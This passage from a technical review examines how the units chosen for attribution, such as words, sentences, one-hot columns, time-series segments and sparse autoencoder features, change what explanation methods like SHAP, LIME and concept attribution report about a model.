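Walker and Ewetz score a sentence by averaging its token scores for methods such as integrated gradients, and by replacing the whole sentence for methods based on removal. In one test, they added the distractor "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the fraction of the original sentences whose score was within 50% of an even share. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, coverage was 0.635 for averaged integrated gradients and 0.420 for sentence replacement. With the 8-billion-parameter version, sentence replacement had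 the higher coverage, at 0.437 compared with 0.151. The two approaches differ in both the attribution method and the way of scoring sentences, so either could explain these differences.

The distractors in this test are also very short, so summing token scores instead of averaging them would favour the longer original sentences. Coverage could then improve without the attribution being any better.

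### Words and fragments of words

Analysts often score a word by adding up the scores of its tokens. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does this with estimated Shapley values for a classifier that detects biased news, and justifies it by the additivity of those values. Adding preserves the total over the whole text, but it can divide the credit between words differently than scoring whole words directly would.

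Suppose a model recognises an emergency only if a note contains both the word "pressure" and the reading "68/40", which the tokenizer splits into three tokens. Adding up the Shapley values of those three tokens gives the reading 3/4 of the credit. Scoring the reading as one unit gives it only 1/2, for the same reason that grouping the lender's occupation columns lowered their share. Splitting a word into more tokens can therefore lower each token's score while raising the word's total.

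Delaunay provides a direct comparison of words and tokens, using the same model and the same 100 texts. The model, Tev1-0.8B, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Delaunay scored both kinds of unit with several methods, and measured how far the model's probability fell after removing the highest-scored 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of units. The average fall is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. These are the results when the model had to choose one of three levels of urgency for invented hospital notes:

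| Method | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 0.443 |
| LIME | 0.464 | 0.459 |
| KernelSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.453 | 0.469 |
| Random order | 0.056 | 0.101 |

Across all tasks, switching units changed the comprehensiveness of the attribution methods by at most 0.02. A related score, which measures how well the highest-scored units preserve the prediction by themselves, changed by up to 0.037. Delaunay concludes that analysts can use words without making attributions less faithful to the model.

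This is reassuring for English, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The random order improved from 0.056 to 0.101, probably because deleting a tenth of the tokens at random damages more words than deleting a tenth of the words. Changing the units therefore made the test harsher, so similar scores don't mean quite the same thing. They also don't show whether the same words ranked highest. And if most words in these texts are single tokens, the two partitions are nearly identical anyway.

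For some methods, the formula itself depends on the units. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split a model's internal activity into one component per token and follow each component through the network, so that the components always add up to the original activity. At each neuron, they divide the output between the components in proportion to

$$e^{a_m}$$

where *a_m* measures how strongly component *m* matches what the neuron responds to. Suppose one token has a match of 2 and ten others have a match of 0. The first has a weight of about 7.4 and the others have a weight of 1 each, so the first gets 42% of the output. If the ten irrelevant tokens form a single component, their match is still 0 but their combined weight falls from 10 to 1. The first token's share rises to 88%.

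Merging tokens before scoring can therefore give very different scores from adding up token scores afterwards. Hong and colleagues ran their quantitative tests on tokens and illustrated word-level scores only with examples, so they showed that the method can score words but didn't measure how much the scores change.

Comparisons between languages give some idea of whether heavy splitting makes attributions worse. *ICE* (2026) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer expands Hindi text 8.1-fold and French text 1.8-fold, yet attributions scored 66% for faithfulness in Hindi and only 15.8% in French, which *ICE* calls "anti-faithful". Splitting can still dilute the scores of individual tokens, but it does not explain why attributions were less faithful in French. The comparison is also limited because the Hindi and French texts came from different datasets.

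Differences between models were just as large. In Turkish, GPT-2 scored 29.7% and Qwen 2.5-7B scored 79.3%, but the two models differ in size and training as well as in tokenizer. Changing a model's tokenizer normally means training a new model, so a cleaner test would train several otherwise identical models with different tokenizers, including one that follows morphemes, and compare their word scores on the same text. Very fine tokenization could also use up the query budget, as Karakaya and Ercetin suggest.

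### Words and sentences

The choice between words and sentences makes a much bigger difference in an experiment by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They asked whether an open model, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, can help explain a closed one. They gave 3,270 yes-or-no questions with short passages to eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in each model's preference for one answer over the other. Then they did the same with single words, using a random sample of 10,000 removals. The prompts averaged about eight sentences and 146 words.

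For each pair of models, they calculated a squared correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the median over all pairs.

| What they compared | Sentences removed | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Models' predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Effects of removal | 0.451 | 0.168 |

An auditor who removed sentences might conclude that two models use moderately similar evidence, while one who removed words would find little similarity. The models and questions are the same in both cases, so this scale effect changes the conclusion and not just the scores.

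The importance of single words may vary more between models because most words change the output only slightly, and because deleting one often leaves an ungrammatical sentence that models handle differently. Agreement between the open models was still fairly high for the size of the internal change caused by removing a word (0.538, compared with 0.843 for sentences), but close to zero for which answer the change pushed the model towards (0.019, compared with 0.201 for sentences).

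Random error is unlikely to explain the moderate agreement for sentences, since repeated measurements agreed at 0.913 or better. Adjusting for the length of the removed text changed the sentence result by less than 0.05. However, Chlenski and colleagues compared different models with each other. Their figures don't show how often a model's highest-scoring word is in its highest-scoring sentence. Measuring that would test more directly whether the units change an explanation.

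Sentence-level conclusions were more reliable when the evidence was concentrated in one sentence. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, 82% of the time Qwen identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o, compared with 29% by chance. In the other prompts, it did so 47% of the time.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) provides some evidence that token scores can be added up to score sentences. Their method uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on each earlier token. They removed random halves of the tokens from 2,000 training examples, with 32 removals per example, and learned which attention weights best predicted the effects. To score a sentence, they added up the weighted attention to its tokens. These scores predicted the effects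 of removing sentences about as well as scores from a ContextCite-style method that needed many new removals for every text.

This success probably depends on the method used to obtain the token scores. Removing many tokens at once shows what happens when repeated information disappears together, which leave-one-out does not show. The main measure of prediction is also a rank correlation, so the summed scores could be consistently too large or too small and still do well.

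Sentence scores can also hide opposing effects, as whole-organ scores could in the CT scans. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical database that lists a drug's effect on migraines and its risk of liver damage. If the benefit raised a model's probability of recommending the drug by 0.6 and the risk lowered it by 0.5, a sentence that mentions both would score only 0.1. Multi-level methods such as MExGen can miss these effects too. They can score large units first and then divide only the most important ones, so they may never divide a sentence whose effects cancel.

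Xiao and colleagues report that their token scores improve accuracy by 11% to 23% over earlier methods. They changed the attribution method as well as using smaller units, so this gain does not show how much the smaller units helped. They calculate Shapley values for a separate predictor that looks up similar passages in the source text, so the scores do not measure how removing a token affects the language model.

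### Sentences in a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and analysts can divide that text into units as well. In *Thought Anchors*, Conmy and colleagues (2025) divide it into sentences. To test a sentence, they let the model continue from that point 100 times, and compare the final answers it reaches after writing that sentence with those it reaches after writing one with a different meaning. They found that a few sentences had an outsized influence, typically those in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

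This procedure replaces a sentence with another that the model could have written, rather than leaving a gap, and everything after it changes too. The choice of unit therefore determines where the new reasoning begins, as well as how much text shares a score.

Conmy and colleagues used two other methods, one that measures attention between sentences and another that blocks attention to a sentence. They found consistent evidence for influential sentences across all three methods. But all three use sentences as units, so this consistency does not show that dividing the text into paragraphs or shorter phrases would identify the same steps. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested both tokens and sentences on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, and their method performed well with each. But they measured how accurately the scores predicted the effects of removing text, not whether the most important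 tokens were in the most important sentences.

The first word of a sentence, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", could be enough to commit a reasoning model to a new approach. The rest of the sentence might then make little difference, even if the sentence as a whole scored highly. Researchers could check this by keeping the first word and having the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. If the final answers hardly changed, the decisive unit would be the word, and the sentence would score highly only because it contains that word.

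## Is the same dependence found in tables and time series?

In a table, the columns can serve as the units. If a lender's model uses age, income and occupation, an analyst can give each of them one score. But developers often alter the columns before the model receives them. Splitting occupation into several yes-or-no columns changes the units. Sorting ages into buckets only coarsens the values of one feature, so it is not strictly a change of input partition. In a time series, such as a recording of a heartbeat, the analyst has to decide where one unit stops and the next begins, as with a photograph.

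### Ages in buckets

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared the rank of age among a model's features before and after they sorted ages into buckets. They scored the features with SHAP, the most widely used software for estimating Shapley values, and used two sets of US census records from Virginia. The first task was to predict from eight features whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The second was to predict from 16 features whether each of 25,524 people had public health insurance.

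In the income task, age's rank moved by as much as 20 places for some people. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. Both results come from experiments that trained a new model for each set of buckets. A model that receives only "30 to 39" has less information about age and may therefore rely on it less, so the attribution may have changed because the model's behaviour did. This would also explain why age became more important on average as the number of buckets grew.

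The shift of 20 places is also less dramatic than it sounds. There are only eight features, so age could move seven places at most if each had a single rank. The other features' columns must therefore be ranked separately. Many of those columns probably have scores close to zero, so a small change in age's score could move it past many of them.

In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the ages it received. For one person in the income task, they divided ages into 12 buckets of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its bucket, which moved age from first to fifth in the attribution ranking.

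Suppose a model adds 0.02 to its output for every year of an applicant's age, and the average age in the baseline group is 45. A 30-year-old's age then has a Shapley value of 0.02 × (30 − 45) = −0.30. Now the analyst replaces every age under 50 with 38 and every higher age with 60. If the baseline average stays at about 45, the value becomes 0.02 × (38 − 45) = −0.14. Age appears to matter about half as much because the replacement moved the applicant's recorded age closer to the average.

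Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, proves that this is always what happens with KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model:

$$\text{SHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\text{SHAP}(f,\;q(x),\;q(B))$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the applicant, *B* is the set of baseline people, and *q* replaces an age with the value for its bucket. The left side is the attribution when *q* is applied to the ages before they reach the model. The right side is the ordinary attribution for a different applicant, aged 38, compared with baseline people whose ages *q* has also changed. Bucketing changes the model's inputs, so keeping the model fixed does not isolate the effect of the explanation method. The attributions with and without buckets are both correct, but the one with buckets is about the 38-year-old rather than the person who applied.

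Patel also measured how large the effect is for typical people. The experiment used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on US census records from 1994 and then kept fixed. It explained the predictions for 120 people, with 12 features that each counted as one unit. Because KernelSHAP samples its masks at random, Patel compared each change in age's score with the difference between two runs on the original ages. The figures for change and rank correlation are medians:

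| Buckets for age | Change in age's score, as a multiple of the run-to-run difference | Rank correlation with the original attribution | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 0.979 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.993 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 1.000 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 17 | 0.993 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.993 | 3.3% |
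| 10, equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 1.000 | 0.8% |

Age's score changed by more than chance would explain in every row, but the ranking of the features hardly changed. The top three features were typically the same, and age typically moved by only one or two places, even with three equal-width buckets, which treat everyone under about 41 as 29. The choice of buckets would therefore have little effect on an analyst's list of the most important features, but it could substantially change what an applicant is told about how much their age counted.

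These results suggest that the person for whom age fell from first to fifth place is unusual. Hwang and colleagues used that case as an illustration, and it involved more buckets than Patel ever used. With ten buckets, Patel found a median shift of zero places. But the two studies used different models and data, and we can infer little from a median about the most affected people.

LIME was less affected than KernelSHAP. Its score for age changed by more than the run-to-run difference in only two of the six rows. However, LIME's scores also varied about seven times as much between runs, so noise could be hiding a similar effect. To make the comparison, Patel had to switch off a default setting in LIME's software that sorts every numerical column into four buckets. With that setting on, ages are coarsened even if the analyst did not choose to do so.

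### Merged categories

Coarsening a category means merging some of its values. When Hwang and colleagues merged White and Black people into one category in the insurance task, the importance of race fell almost to zero. They describe the model as fixed, although a later passage implies that they retrained it on the altered data. If the model was fixed, it could no longer tell the two groups apart, so a low score is correct for the altered inputs but is not evidence that the model ignores race when it receives the original categories.

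The scores still added up to the predicted outcome for about 98% of people, so checking the explanations against the predictions would not have revealed the problem. A company that wanted a protected feature to look unimportant could choose its buckets or categories to make it look that way.

In the income task, Hwang and colleagues also retrained the model after reducing race to two categories, one group and everyone else. When that group was White people, the average importance of race fell only slightly, but race ranked first for far fewer people. The apparent effect of merging the categories therefore depends on whether the analyst reports average importance or the top-ranked feature.

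### One category in several columns

Many models accept only numbers, so developers often use one-hot encoding, which replaces a category such as occupation with a yes-or-no column for each possible value. A doctor has a 1 in the "doctor" column and a 0 in all the others. SHAP gives each column its own score, and analysts commonly add these scores to get one for the whole category, as Hwang and colleagues did for race.

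The table compares the lender's decision tree from earlier (second row) with two others. All three approve only applicants who earn more than $40,000 and pass a test on occupation. As before, we compare a doctor who earns $90,000 with a clerk who earns $30,000.

| Test on occupation | Occupation columns, summed | Occupation as one unit |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "doctor" is 1 and "clerk" is 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
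| "doctor" is 1 or "clerk" is 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first two trees make the same decision about every real applicant, because a person with a 1 for "doctor" always has a 0 for "clerk". But the summed scores suggest that occupation matters as much as income in the first tree and twice as much in the second. The third tree makes the same decisions about doctors and clerks as the first two, and differs only in approving well-paid people in other jobs, such as nurses. This difference lowers occupation's summed score to 1/3, although no nurse appears in the comparison.

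Masking the columns separately creates one applicant with neither job and another with both. Nurses affect the result because the tree treats the applicant with neither job like a nurse. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) avoids such meaningless combinations by masking the original feature before encoding it, so each category gets one score. When all the occupation columns change together, the applicant is always either a doctor or a clerk, and the three trees get the same scores.

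TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for decision trees, lacked this option, so Laberge and Pequignot adapted it. Their algorithm follows the same paths through the tree but records which groups of columns a path has tested, rather than which individual columns. A path that could be reached only by taking one occupation column from the doctor and another from the clerk adds nothing to the scores.

The sum can be wrong even when the method avoids impossible applicants. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, handle absent features by averaging the model's output over people who share the known features. This rules out an applicant with two jobs, but splitting a category into columns still adds units to the Shapley calculation, which can change the credit for every feature, including the numerical ones. They prove that treating the columns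 as one unit gives the category and the other features the same scores they would have without encoding.

In an artificial example with one categorical and three numerical features, the summed score for the categorical feature often had the wrong sign. The sign also depended on whether the encoding used a column for every value or left one out as redundant. An analyst could therefore report that the feature raised the prediction when it had lowered it.

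Amoukou and colleagues also tried both calculations on census data, using a random forest with four categorical features: marital status, type of employer, race and education. Across 5,000 people, the two calculations ranked the features differently in 10% of cases. Education looked important when they summed its columns but unimportant when they treated it as one unit. It has more categories than the other three features, which may be why summing made it look more important. They warn that the difference could be larger or smaller on other data.

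*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a "common misconception" to add up the Shapley values of a categorical feature's columns. It recommends the Owen value instead, which divides the feature's group Shapley value among those columns.

Grouping these columns is unusually well justified because they record a single fact and cannot vary independently. There is no equally good reason for choosing to treat income and savings as one unit or as two.

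### Stretches of time

Analysts usually divide a time series into segments of consecutive measurements, because scoring every measurement separately would require too many queries, as it would for the pixels of a photograph. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight ways of choosing the segments. The simplest cuts the series into equal lengths. The others place boundaries where the signal changes, such as in its average or shape.

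The researchers used five datasets of arm movements, hand gestures, eye movements, the brightness of stars and people lifting weights. The series ranged from 150 to 4,767 time points. For each dataset, they trained four different classifiers and estimated Shapley values for the segments. They evaluated the attributions with two tests. One corrupts the points with the highest attributions and measures how far the classifier's probability falls. The other subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, with replacement values taken from a typical series of a different class.

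The quality scores hardly varied with the segmentation method for most combinations of dataset and classifier. Equal-length segments did as well as or better than most of the alternatives, which often took much longer to compute. These results are the best evidence so far against a large zoning effect. In photographs, by comparison, superpixels scored somewhat better than squares.

Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the segmentation method. This is plausible, given how much the number of units affected the results for images, but their evidence for it is weaker. Their reported comparisons vary the segmentation method, the baseline and the way of corrupting the series, but never the number of segments alone.

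Results varied notably in three cases. In two of them, which used the classifier MiniRocket on one of the arm-movement datasets and on the weightlifting data, the choice of baseline explained most of the variation. Segmentation mattered mainly in the third, which used the neural network ResNet to classify stars. Three of the segmentation methods produced very uneven segments there. They scored worse than the others when the test corrupted the series with random noise and a baseline of zero, but better when it replaced points with an overall average.

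The other datasets may show so little variation because the segmentations were nearly the same. Papadeas and colleagues acknowledge that the methods often produced very similar segments, which they say largely explains why equal-length segments did so well. When the boundaries differ so little, the scores should be similar even if the attribution is very sensitive to boundaries.

Their measure of similarity also considers only how even the segment lengths are, so it can miss a change in where the boundaries fall. Suppose we cut a series into ten equal segments and then shift every boundary by half a segment, which leaves nine full segments and a half segment at each end. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even, these lengths would score about 0.99, even though every new boundary falls midway between two old ones. A shifted grid like this would test the zoning effect better than most of the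 algorithms.

### Correcting for the length of a segment

The tests remove individual time points, but the Shapley values belong to whole segments, so the tester has to convert one into the other. A simple method gives every point the full score of its segment. Papadeas and colleagues propose dividing the score by the segment's length instead:

$$\phi_t=\frac{\phi_S}{|S|}$$

where *φ_S* is the score of segment *S*, |*S*| is the number of time points in it, and *φ_t* is the score of each of those points. The points' scores then add up to the segment's score.

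Suppose a segment of 100 points scores 0.6 and one of 10 points scores 0.3. Without the correction, each point gets its segment's full score, so the tester removes the long segment first. The correction divides each score by the segment's length, giving 0.006 and 0.03 per point, which puts the short segment first. This order is better for the test because removing the short segment has a larger effect per point.

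The correction improved the quality scores in most cases, especially for methods that produced uneven segments. It made almost no difference to equal-length segments, because it divides all their scores by about the same number. Some of the apparent disadvantage of uneven segments therefore came from the conversion rather than the boundaries.

Dividing a segment's score by its length has the same weakness as averaging the scores of tokens or pixels. A long segment can rank low even if it contains the most important moment in the series.

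### Segments that follow a pattern

Most of the methods that Papadeas and colleagues tested look for changes in the signal, which may be unrelated to the classification. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHAPEX* that segments should follow the patterns that distinguish the classes. In a heart recording, for example, the sharp spike of each beat is important for diagnosing an irregular rhythm. Equal-length segments can cut the spike in two or combine it with an unrelated part of the signal.

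Their method learns short typical patterns from labelled training data, finds the parts of a new series that match them, and calculates Shapley values for those parts. When they replaced these segments with equal-length ones on two real datasets, the quality scores fell. This suggests that segment boundaries can matter more than the results of Papadeas and colleagues imply, if the alternative segmentations differ enough.

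But it is not a pure zoning effect, because the matching parts can differ from the equal segments in number and length. They can also leave gaps, so they do not form an input partition. Huang and colleagues also learn the patterns from the correct labels, not from the classifier they want to explain. If the classifier relies on something else, such as a faulty sensor, the matching parts might not isolate it.

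A smaller experiment appears in *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which introduces a method whose units combine related measurements over a stretch of time. Varying the method's minimum segment length on one dataset had little effect on the results. The minimum affects only segments that would otherwise be shorter, so this change too may have moved few boundaries.

### Do equal quality scores mean the same moments?

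Two attributions can get the same quality score but rank different parts of a series highest. Suppose a heart recording contains two abnormal beats, and each adds 0.2 to the classifier's probability of a disorder. One segmentation keeps the first beat whole and cuts the second in half, and the other does the opposite. If neither half of a beat has any effect alone, each half scores 0.1 and the whole beat scores 0.2, so each attribution ranks the uncut beat highest. Removing either beat lowers the probability by 0.2, so a deletion test that starts with the top-ranked beat would measure the same initial drop for both attributions. A doctor who looked only at the highest-scored segment would examine a different beat in each case.

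Quality scores can also fail to show whether an attribution has found the right moments. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used artificial series in which the points that distinguished the classes were known. Tests that corrupt the series often rated the attributions as better for one class, while a comparison with the known points rated them as better for the other. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) points out that an average over all the series can hide such differences. Papadeas and colleagues' two tests also sometimes disagreed. For MiniRocket on the arm-movement data, one favoured a baseline of zero and the other an average.

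Changing the segmentation method therefore rarely made the attributions better or worse by these tests, but the results do not show how often it changed which moments ranked highest. Similar segmentations probably picked out similar moments, though this is inferred from the boundaries, not the quality scores.

Researchers could measure this directly with artificial series that contain a planted pattern. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing attributions, includes measures such as the share of total attribution that falls within the pattern and whether the highest-scored point lies inside it. Calculating these for several segmentations would show whether the attributions fall on the pattern in every case, provided that the classifier has learned to use the pattern.

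The simplest test for real recordings doesn't require knowing the right answer. An analyst could score a series in equal-length segments, shift the boundaries by half a segment, score it again, and count how many of the highest-scored time points appear in both attributions. Repeated runs with the same boundaries would again show how much disagreement to expect from chance.

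## Do concepts learned from the model remove the analyst's choice?

In every case so far, an analyst chose the units, whether superpixels, words or segments of a heartbeat. But a model computes its own features as it processes an input. If researchers could identify and score those features, they would not have to divide the input themselves. For "The film was not good", the right unit might be an internal feature for "negated praise", and researchers would not need to decide whether "not" and "good" belong together.

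### Concepts defined by examples

Concept attribution scores ideas such as "striped" instead of regions of an image. The best-known method is TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Each layer of the classifier turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called activations. The analyst picks a layer and fits a linear boundary between the activations of the two sets. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped set, represents "striped". The score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction would raise the output for "zebra".

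The analyst no longer divides the photograph, but has to choose the concepts and the examples that define them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) explained a scene classifier using different probe datasets, which are the labelled images that supply the concepts. Changing the probe dataset changed which concepts appeared to explain the same model, partly because these methods can only report concepts that somebody has labelled.

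### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its concepts from the model's activations, without labels. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activations *h* at one layer for every token. They then train a small network to rewrite each *h* as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$\hat h=b+\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

Each direction *d_j* is a feature, *z_j* is how active that feature is on the token, and *b* is a constant. The full set of features is called a dictionary, and it usually contains many more features than *h* has numbers. Training minimises

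$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* most active features on each token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it. To score it on a prompt, they can set its activity to zero, run the rest of the model and record how the output changes, much as they would with a masked word.

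A dictionary is not strictly an input partition, because dozens of features can be active on the same token, their directions can overlap, and together they may not fully reconstruct the model's activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. But nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the dictionaries left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

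The remainder can affect an explanation. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Samuel Marks and colleagues traced circuits, which are small sets of features that together produce a behaviour. They kept the remainder as an extra unit, and removing it severely disrupted the model. The circuits they interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means matching the full model's performance on the task.

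Partition sensitivity therefore doesn't strictly apply to dictionaries, but an analyst can still ask whether a conclusion changes when one reasonable dictionary replaces another.

### Larger dictionaries

Before training an autoencoder, the analyst has to choose how many features it will have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether autoencoders of different sizes learn the same set of features, or dictionary. It compares eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, by "stitching", which means adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the stitched version counts it twice.

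Features from the larger dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", so an analyst with the smallest dictionary could not have given that phrase its own score.

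Larger dictionaries also contain features that combine several simpler ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one.

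The training objective favours combined features. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" each have length 1 and are at right angles. Activating both at a strength of 1 incurs a penalty of 2*λ*. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 needs a strength of √2 to produce the same activations, so its penalty is about 1.41*λ*. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the combined feature has the lower total loss.

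This can change an attribution. If the model's answer depends only on colour, the six-feature dictionary gives "blue" all the credit and "square" none. The nine-feature dictionary gives the credit to "blue square", and an analyst might conclude that the shape mattered too. The difference resembles a scale effect, except that here the dictionary with more units is the one that combines colour and shape.

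Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones, from a set of 2,304. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into components that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the simpler directions explained only 55% of the variance in the original ones, so the components may leave out much of the Einstein feature.

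A related problem, feature absorption, can make a feature inactive where it should be active. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the "lion" feature can absorb the L feature's direction and leave the L feature at zero. This lowers the penalty in the same way as the blue square. An analyst who removed the L feature to test whether the first letter of "lion" mattered would then see no effect, even if the model relied on that letter.

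Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, one of which is that no feature is active only when another is. A "lion" feature would break this condition if the feature for words starting with L were active on all of them. Absorption and splitting can therefore come from the objective itself, so optimizing it better would not remove them.

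Some dictionaries change less with size. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for a model that processes molecules. In early layers, over 80% of the smaller dictionary's features had a nearly identical counterpart in the larger one (similarity above 0.9). In other layers, 55% to 65% did. These figures don't count the new features that the larger dictionary adds.

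### Different random seeds

Training starts from random numbers, so two analysts who make all the same choices can still get different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, then paired up their features. They counted a pair as shared if the two features had a similarity of at least 0.7 both in the direction that detects the feature and in the direction that writes it back into the reconstruction. Only 30% of features were shared in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia-160M. Even across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so a feature that is easy to interpret may be missing from the next run.

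Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more reassuring results. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Their matching rule was looser, since it compared only the directions used for reconstruction. The features that rarely reappeared also mattered less, because masking four times as many of them damaged the model's predictions less than masking reproducible ones.

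As a group, the unstable features pointed into roughly the same part of the activation space in every run. The runs may therefore be dividing the same region differently, which would be close to a zoning effect.

Stability also depends on the design of the autoencoder. In a nested design, one dictionary has to work at several levels of sparsity, so the most active features must give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves and each further group must improve it. The table compares this design with others, where "stable" features are those that reappeared in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" features are those that reappeared in at most 5%.

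| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Nested TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

The nested dictionary explains almost as much variance as TopK with 48 active features, and many more of its features are stable, so worse reconstruction alone doesn't explain its greater stability. But more than a quarter of its features still fall below the 95% mark, and an analyst still has to choose the sparsity levels.

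An attribution usually reports only the highest-scoring features, which can be the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed GPT-2's predictions. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan trace the differences between training runs to a single direction that dominates the activations. A dictionary can represent this direction with one feature aligned exactly with it, or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel out. Removing one of those several features upsets the cancellation, so each looks important, and each training run produces a different set. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features that recurred across runs rose from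 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. In two Gemma models, where the direction was less dominant, the share was already 87% and 92%.

This fits the results of Gerasimov and colleagues. The troublesome features make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so masking unstable features at random would rarely reveal them.

Two features can point in similar directions but have different effects, because they can be active on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects in vision encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from a dictionary with another seed, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Across three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size,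 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the agreement was not a coincidence, but in the worst case most features had no counterpart with a similar effect.

Even a fixed dictionary does not determine the attribution scores. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that with some dictionaries, two autoencoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different features. For example, suppose the dictionary has three directions of length 1 (east, north and north-east), and the activations are 2 units east and 1 unit north. One autoencoder could use 2 of "east" and 1 of "north", and another could use 1 of "east" and √2 of "north-east". Both reconstructions are exact and use two features. If the model's output is the sum of the two coordinates, which is 3, the largest contribution is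 2 in both cases, but it comes from "east" with the first autoencoder and "north-east" with the second. The most important feature therefore changes even though the model, input and dictionary stay the same.

In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, 40 features were active on each token. Matched features from different runs had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active features had a Jaccard index of only 0.40, so they shared about 23 of the 40. Letting features have negative as well as positive activity raised the index to 0.63, or about 31 shared features, but made the reconstruction slightly worse.

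### Grouping features by hand in attribution graphs

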